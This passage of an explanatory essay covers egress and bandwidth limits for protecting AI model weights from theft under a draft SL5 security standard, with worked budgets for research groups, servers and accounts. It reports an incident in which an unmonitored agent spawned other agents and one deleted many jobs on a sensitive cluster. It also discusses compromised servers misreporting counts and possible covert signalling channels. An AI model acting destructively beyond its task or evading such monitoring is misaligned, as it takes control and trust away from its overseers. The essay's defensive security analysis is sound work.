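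No other large AI company seems to have published a comparable account of limits on the volume of data leaving its model servers, though some may use such limits without announcing them. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former security executive from Google DeepMind contributed to the draft SL5 standard, but Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

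### The draft SL5 standard

SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale. Thiergart and colleagues' first draft, from March 2026, is meant to protect against attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at AI companies falls short of SL5. It expects AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5.

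The draft puts the weights and the systems that have to read them in weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of a larger company network that has no outside connections. Researchers and AI agents work in the larger network and send requests to the models in the enclaves, so the bandwidth limit applies between the models and the company's own staff. The network may not contain publicly accessible systems, which rules out an ordinary chatbot. The draft does permit inference for internal use. Thiergart (2025) had asked in *Security*, a talk from the year before, whether a company could keep running inference at all at this level.

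Hardware caps the data leaving each enclave. The owner sets the cap based on the model's size, so that even an undetected theft would take unacceptably long. Thiergart and colleagues treat bandwidth accounting as an additional layer, along with monitoring for hidden messages and unusual traffic patterns. If the accounting software fails or an attacker bypasses it, the hardware still limits the loss.

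The draft suggests several ways to stay under the cap. The owner can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or process results there and send out only a summary. A protected model can also write a plan for an experiment that a weaker model outside the enclave carries out. The owner can also remove thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, sending only the answer cuts the text sent out by a factor of 11.

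As with compressing text, this restricts a compromised server only if the owner then lowers the cap. The disadvantage is that researchers often need to read the reasoning, especially if they study why models misbehave. They could run automated monitors inside the enclave and export only the passages that the monitors flag.

Anthropic already summarizes its models' reasoning, though it does so to hinder distillation. According to ai.rud.is, a smaller model also shortens much of the text that Claude Fable 5 writes between tool calls. Such summaries would save output bandwidth only if the smaller model ran on the protected side of the cap.

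The draft leaves the bandwidth thresholds open, and they depend heavily on how far a thief can compress the weights. Suppose the owner of a 1-terabyte model wants any theft to take at least two years. If the thief has to send the full terabyte, the cap can be 1.37 gigabytes a day. If the thief can shrink the weights 16-fold, the cap has to be 86 megabytes a day, which is enough for about 39 million tokens. The owner also has to decide whether two years is long enough, since some attackers may be willing to wait that long.

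Either cap would rule out some ordinary work. Two sites training a model together can need to exchange gradients. One full set for a trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes at 16 bits per number, which would take four years to send at 1.37 gigabytes a day. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require encrypted physical media for transfers that exceed the cap. They speculate that sites could exchange gradients this way once a day, but acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible.

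### How the two limits combine

A host cap limits all traffic on the cable, including channels the owner forgot to list. But it cannot distinguish one researcher's adapters from answers sent to a thousand people.

A count at the interface can show this, because it records who made each request and what kind of output they received. It does not need to keep the content, so it could cover customers whose conversations a company does not monitor, such as the users of Claude on classified government networks whom Anthropic mentions in its February 2026 risk report.

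The two limits combine as follows:

most data out per day = min(H, G + U) + S

H is the hardware cap on the hosts, and G is the total the gateway allows through. U is the data that leaves by routes the gateway does not count, and S is what an attacker can signal without adding bytes, for instance by delaying packets. Suppose H is 8 gigabytes and G is 5 gigabytes. If the gateway is the only way out, U is zero and the limit is 5 gigabytes plus S. If the owner forgot about a 2-gigabyte stream of performance data, the limit is 7 gigabytes plus S. If the owner forgot about a 100-gigabyte backup, the hardware stops everything above 8 gigabytes, provided the backup uses the same capped cable.

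G limits output only if the attacker cannot change the count. A compromised server that counts its own output can send 50 gigabytes and report 5. The gateway therefore needs its own administrators, and the model server must not be able to update the gateway's software. The hardware cap needs the same protection, since an attacker with access to an administrator's account could otherwise raise it.

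| Attacker | Interface count | Host cap |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user with one account | limits what the account receives | holds, but is much looser |
| Compromised server, gateway intact | limits what passes through the gateway | limits everything on the cable |
| Compromised server and gateway | no limit | limits everything on the cable |
| Person carrying out a storage device | no limit | no limit |

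The owner can also check the two counts against each other. If the gateway counted 2 gigabytes in a day and the meter on the cable counted 5, the owner needs to explain the other 3. Some of the difference will be packet headers and other overhead, which the owner can measure in advance. The rest is traffic that the gateway missed.

An incident at Anthropic shows how a count based on logs could miss traffic. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The company neither logged nor automatically monitored that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake while trying to delete its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A meter on the cable would have counted anything those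 agents sent out of the cluster, even with no record of who had started them.

The gateway can also check that every message leaving an inference server corresponds to an incoming request, as Rinberg and colleagues recommend in their verification paper. A compromised server then cannot start sending data on its own, so a thief needs an accomplice who keeps making requests. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend checking customers' identities, which makes it harder for the accomplice to stay anonymous.

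The owner can lower the cap further by dividing the service into parts. Brown and colleagues suggest limiting transfers between internal systems and separating the language-model servers from the machines that send users the finished output. If those machines also add images or video, they need a much higher limit than the language model does. Separating them keeps the language model's weights off the machines with the most bandwidth.

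### A research group's day

An imaginary research group of 20 people uses a protected 1-terabyte model through an internal interface. In one day the group receives 50 million tokens of text, with the top five logprobs for each token, and 100,000 error messages, each of them one of 32 fixed codes. It also exports 20 adapters of 200 megabytes each. A token carries 17.6 bits, and each logprob entry consists of a token and an 8-bit number.

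| Output | Number | Bits each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | 50 million | 17.6 | 110 MB |
| Logprob entries | 250 million | 25.6 | 800 MB |
| Error codes | 100,000 | 5 | 0.06 MB |
| Adapters | 20 | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 4,000 MB |
| All output | | | about 4,910 MB |

The adapters make up 81 percent of the total and the text only 2 percent. Checking the text by regenerating it would therefore lengthen the theft only from 204 days to 208, even though Rinberg and colleagues found that this check could reduce the text's capacity for hidden data more than 200-fold. The group would gain far more by keeping its adapters on the server.

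| What the group exports | Per day | Time to steal 1 TB | Time if the weights shrink 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the list | 4.9 GB | 204 days | 13 days |
| Everything except adapters | 910 MB | about 1,100 days | 69 days |
| Text, errors and one 8-bit logprob per token | 160 MB | 17 years | 13 months |
| Text and errors | 110 MB | 25 years | 19 months |

These are minimum times because they assume that stolen weights replace every result the group was supposed to receive. The third row replaces the five logprob entries with only the logprob of the token the model chose. The gateway already has that token, so the entry needs only 8 bits. For work that uses only that logprob, this is an easy way to save 750 megabytes a day.

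The host cap has to allow for how the server formats this data. Many interfaces send logprobs as readable text, with labels and punctuation around each number. If an entry takes 50 characters, 250 million entries take up 12.5 gigabytes instead of 0.8. With the answers and adapters, the hosts would need a cap of about 16.7 gigabytes a day. An attacker who had also taken over the gateway could use the whole cap to steal the model in 60 days instead of 204. To prevent this, the server can send compact binary numbers across the capped cable, and the gateway can then convert them to readable text.

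### Adding up hosts and accounts

A budget of 4.9 gigabytes a day is reassuring for one group, but a company with 40 such groups could send out 196 gigabytes a day without any group exceeding its limit. A thief who could use all of that output would need about five days to copy the full-size weights, or under eight hours if they were compressed 16-fold.

Limits on individual servers fail in the same way. If 200 servers hold the model and each may send 5 gigabytes a day, they can send the whole terabyte in one day by each sending a different half of one percent of the weights. The cap therefore has to apply to the cable that all the servers share. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects upload limits against theft to apply to a large unit such as a whole data center, and limits meant to prevent training across many machines to apply to small groups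 of chips. A 10-hour delay for each transfer might be enough to discourage that kind of training, but stopping a theft requires a much longer delay.

Even a cap on a data center covers only one copy of the model. Anthropic offers its main models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and each site that holds the same weights adds its own cap to the total a thief could take. In 2025 Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent security controls. Its examples included multi-factor authentication and audit logs but not egress limits. According to ai.rud.is, the company's August 2026 report lists the spread of computing across providers with uneven security as one reason that protecting weights is getting harder. The SL5 draft allows several enclaves at different sites but forbids direct network connections between them. If the enclaves hold the same model, their caps still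 have to be added together.

Limits on each account present a similar problem. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 used about 24,000 accounts, so together they could have received about 24,000 times the limit for one account. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested this way by 90 to 99 percent. That is encouraging for preventing imitation, but it does not reduce how much a compromised server could send to the remaining accounts. The owner therefore still needs a limit on total output across all accounts.

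### Totals over time

The daily counter resets every midnight, so it does not track the total amount of data an attacker has accumulated. At 4.9 gigabytes a day, the research group receives about 1.8 terabytes in a year, almost twice the size of the model. An attacker could therefore copy the whole model within a year without exceeding the daily limit.

To prevent this, the owner can set a lifetime budget smaller than the smallest useful copy of the weights. If the weights can shrink 16-fold, that copy takes up 62.5 gigabytes. The group would use up the budget in 13 days with adapters, 69 days without them, and 19 months if it received only text and error codes. A lifetime limit is therefore realistic for some small groups that can work with text, but not for a group that exports adapters every day.

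A lifetime budget should follow the base weights rather than the product name. If a company fine-tunes a model slightly and resets the counter for the new version, a thief can continue from the same place, because most of the weights will have barely changed. A counter can also reset by accident if it exists only in a machine's working memory and the machine restarts, so it has to save its total to permanent storage and block traffic when it cannot read the last saved value.

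Busy days are another difficulty. Suppose the group normally needs 5 gigabytes a day but occasionally needs 25. A daily cap of 25 gigabytes would let an attacker take the model in 40 days. The owner could instead let unused allowance accumulate up to a fixed reserve. If the allowance grows by r gigabytes a day and the reserve holds B, the most that can leave in t days is

B + r × t

With r at 5 and B at 20, a group that has saved its allowance can still send 25 gigabytes in one day.

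Stealing the terabyte would take 196 days with the reserve and 200 days without it. If the weights were shrunk 16-fold, the theft would take 8.5 days with the reserve and 2.5 days with the flat daily cap of 25 gigabytes.

### Traffic that nobody counted

Servers send out a lot of data that no user asked for. If 1,000 servers each report a kilobyte of performance data every second, they send 86 gigabytes a day, nearly 18 times the research group's budget. The owner can collect these reports inside the protected area and send out only summaries. Crash reports need particular care because they can include a copy of the machine's memory, which on a model server contains weights.

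Incoming data also creates outgoing traffic, because under the usual internet protocol a computer confirms the packets it receives. If it sends a 40-byte confirmation for every two packets of 1,500 bytes, downloading 10 terabytes of training data produces about 130 gigabytes of confirmations. A one-way link for incoming data avoids this traffic but needs another way to recover lost packets.

Backups of the weights contain the whole model, so they cannot go over the capped cable. The owner has to keep them inside the enclave or move them on encrypted drives. On a cloud service, a server might be able to copy files over the provider's own network into storage that belongs to someone else. Anthropic uses technical controls to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

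A bandwidth limit does not stop someone from physically carrying the weights out. Thiergart mentioned in 2025 that AI companies still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. To prevent physical theft, the SL5 draft requires two-person rules and strict control of entrances. It also requires shielded racks, partly because an advanced model might be able to send signals through a machine's electromagnetic emissions. A thief who has an encrypted drive needs only its key, and a 256-bit key fits in 15 output tokens, so the key should never be on a machine that can answer requests.

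An owner can test for missing entries. The security catalog that the SL5 draft builds on calls for regular exfiltration tests. In such a test, a friendly team could try to get a large file of random data out of the enclave. If they recover more than the budget allows, the accounting has missed a channel.

### Dividing the budget

A company can set budgets for each user, each project and the model's whole lifetime, and release a response only if it fits within all of them. It should use only the shared limits to calculate how long a theft would take. For the research group, the company might allow each person 400 megabytes a day and the project 5 gigabytes. The personal limits add up to 8 gigabytes, but the project can still send only 5. Personal limits prevent one careless script from using up everyone's allowance and make it easier to notice an account that suddenly receives far more than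 usual.

When a budget runs out, the safest response is to stop all output until someone investigates, but this gives an attacker, or a colleague with a badly written program, an easy way to halt everyone's work. A gentler policy would cut the largest outputs first. The gateway could drop the extra logprobs and hold adapters until the next day while text continues from a reserve. A full day's text takes only 110 megabytes, so the reserve would be small, but it has to count toward the cap. The security team also needs a reserve, because it may have to retrieve logs during an attack that has used up the rest of the budget.

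Some projects will have good reasons to exceed their share. A second person should approve any increase, and the extra data should still count toward the lifetime total. The SL5 draft already calls for two people to authorize sensitive operations on protected models, and raising a bandwidth limit could be one of them.

A budget in bytes lets researchers choose between adapters and text, but some work is too large for it. Researchers who study a model's internal activity may want to save the numbers that each layer produces. In a model with 100 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer at 16 bits each, these numbers take up 1.6 megabytes per token. The group's entire daily budget would cover about 3,000 tokens, or a few pages of text.

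The SL5 draft puts such work inside the enclave, where it does not use the output budget. But the draft bans interactive coding there and requires staff to test and sign every program before it runs. Researchers who usually revise their code after each result would have to wait between attempts. They could develop the code outside on a less sensitive model, though some problems will appear only on the protected one.

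Thiergart argued in 2025 that the extreme separation of information in government secrecy programs would reduce productivity too much at AI companies. Output budgets are milder, since they let most people keep using the model, but their effect on productivity depends on details that companies have not published. If the limits are too tight, researchers will ask for exceptions, and the owner will have to count each exception toward the total or the bound will no longer hold.
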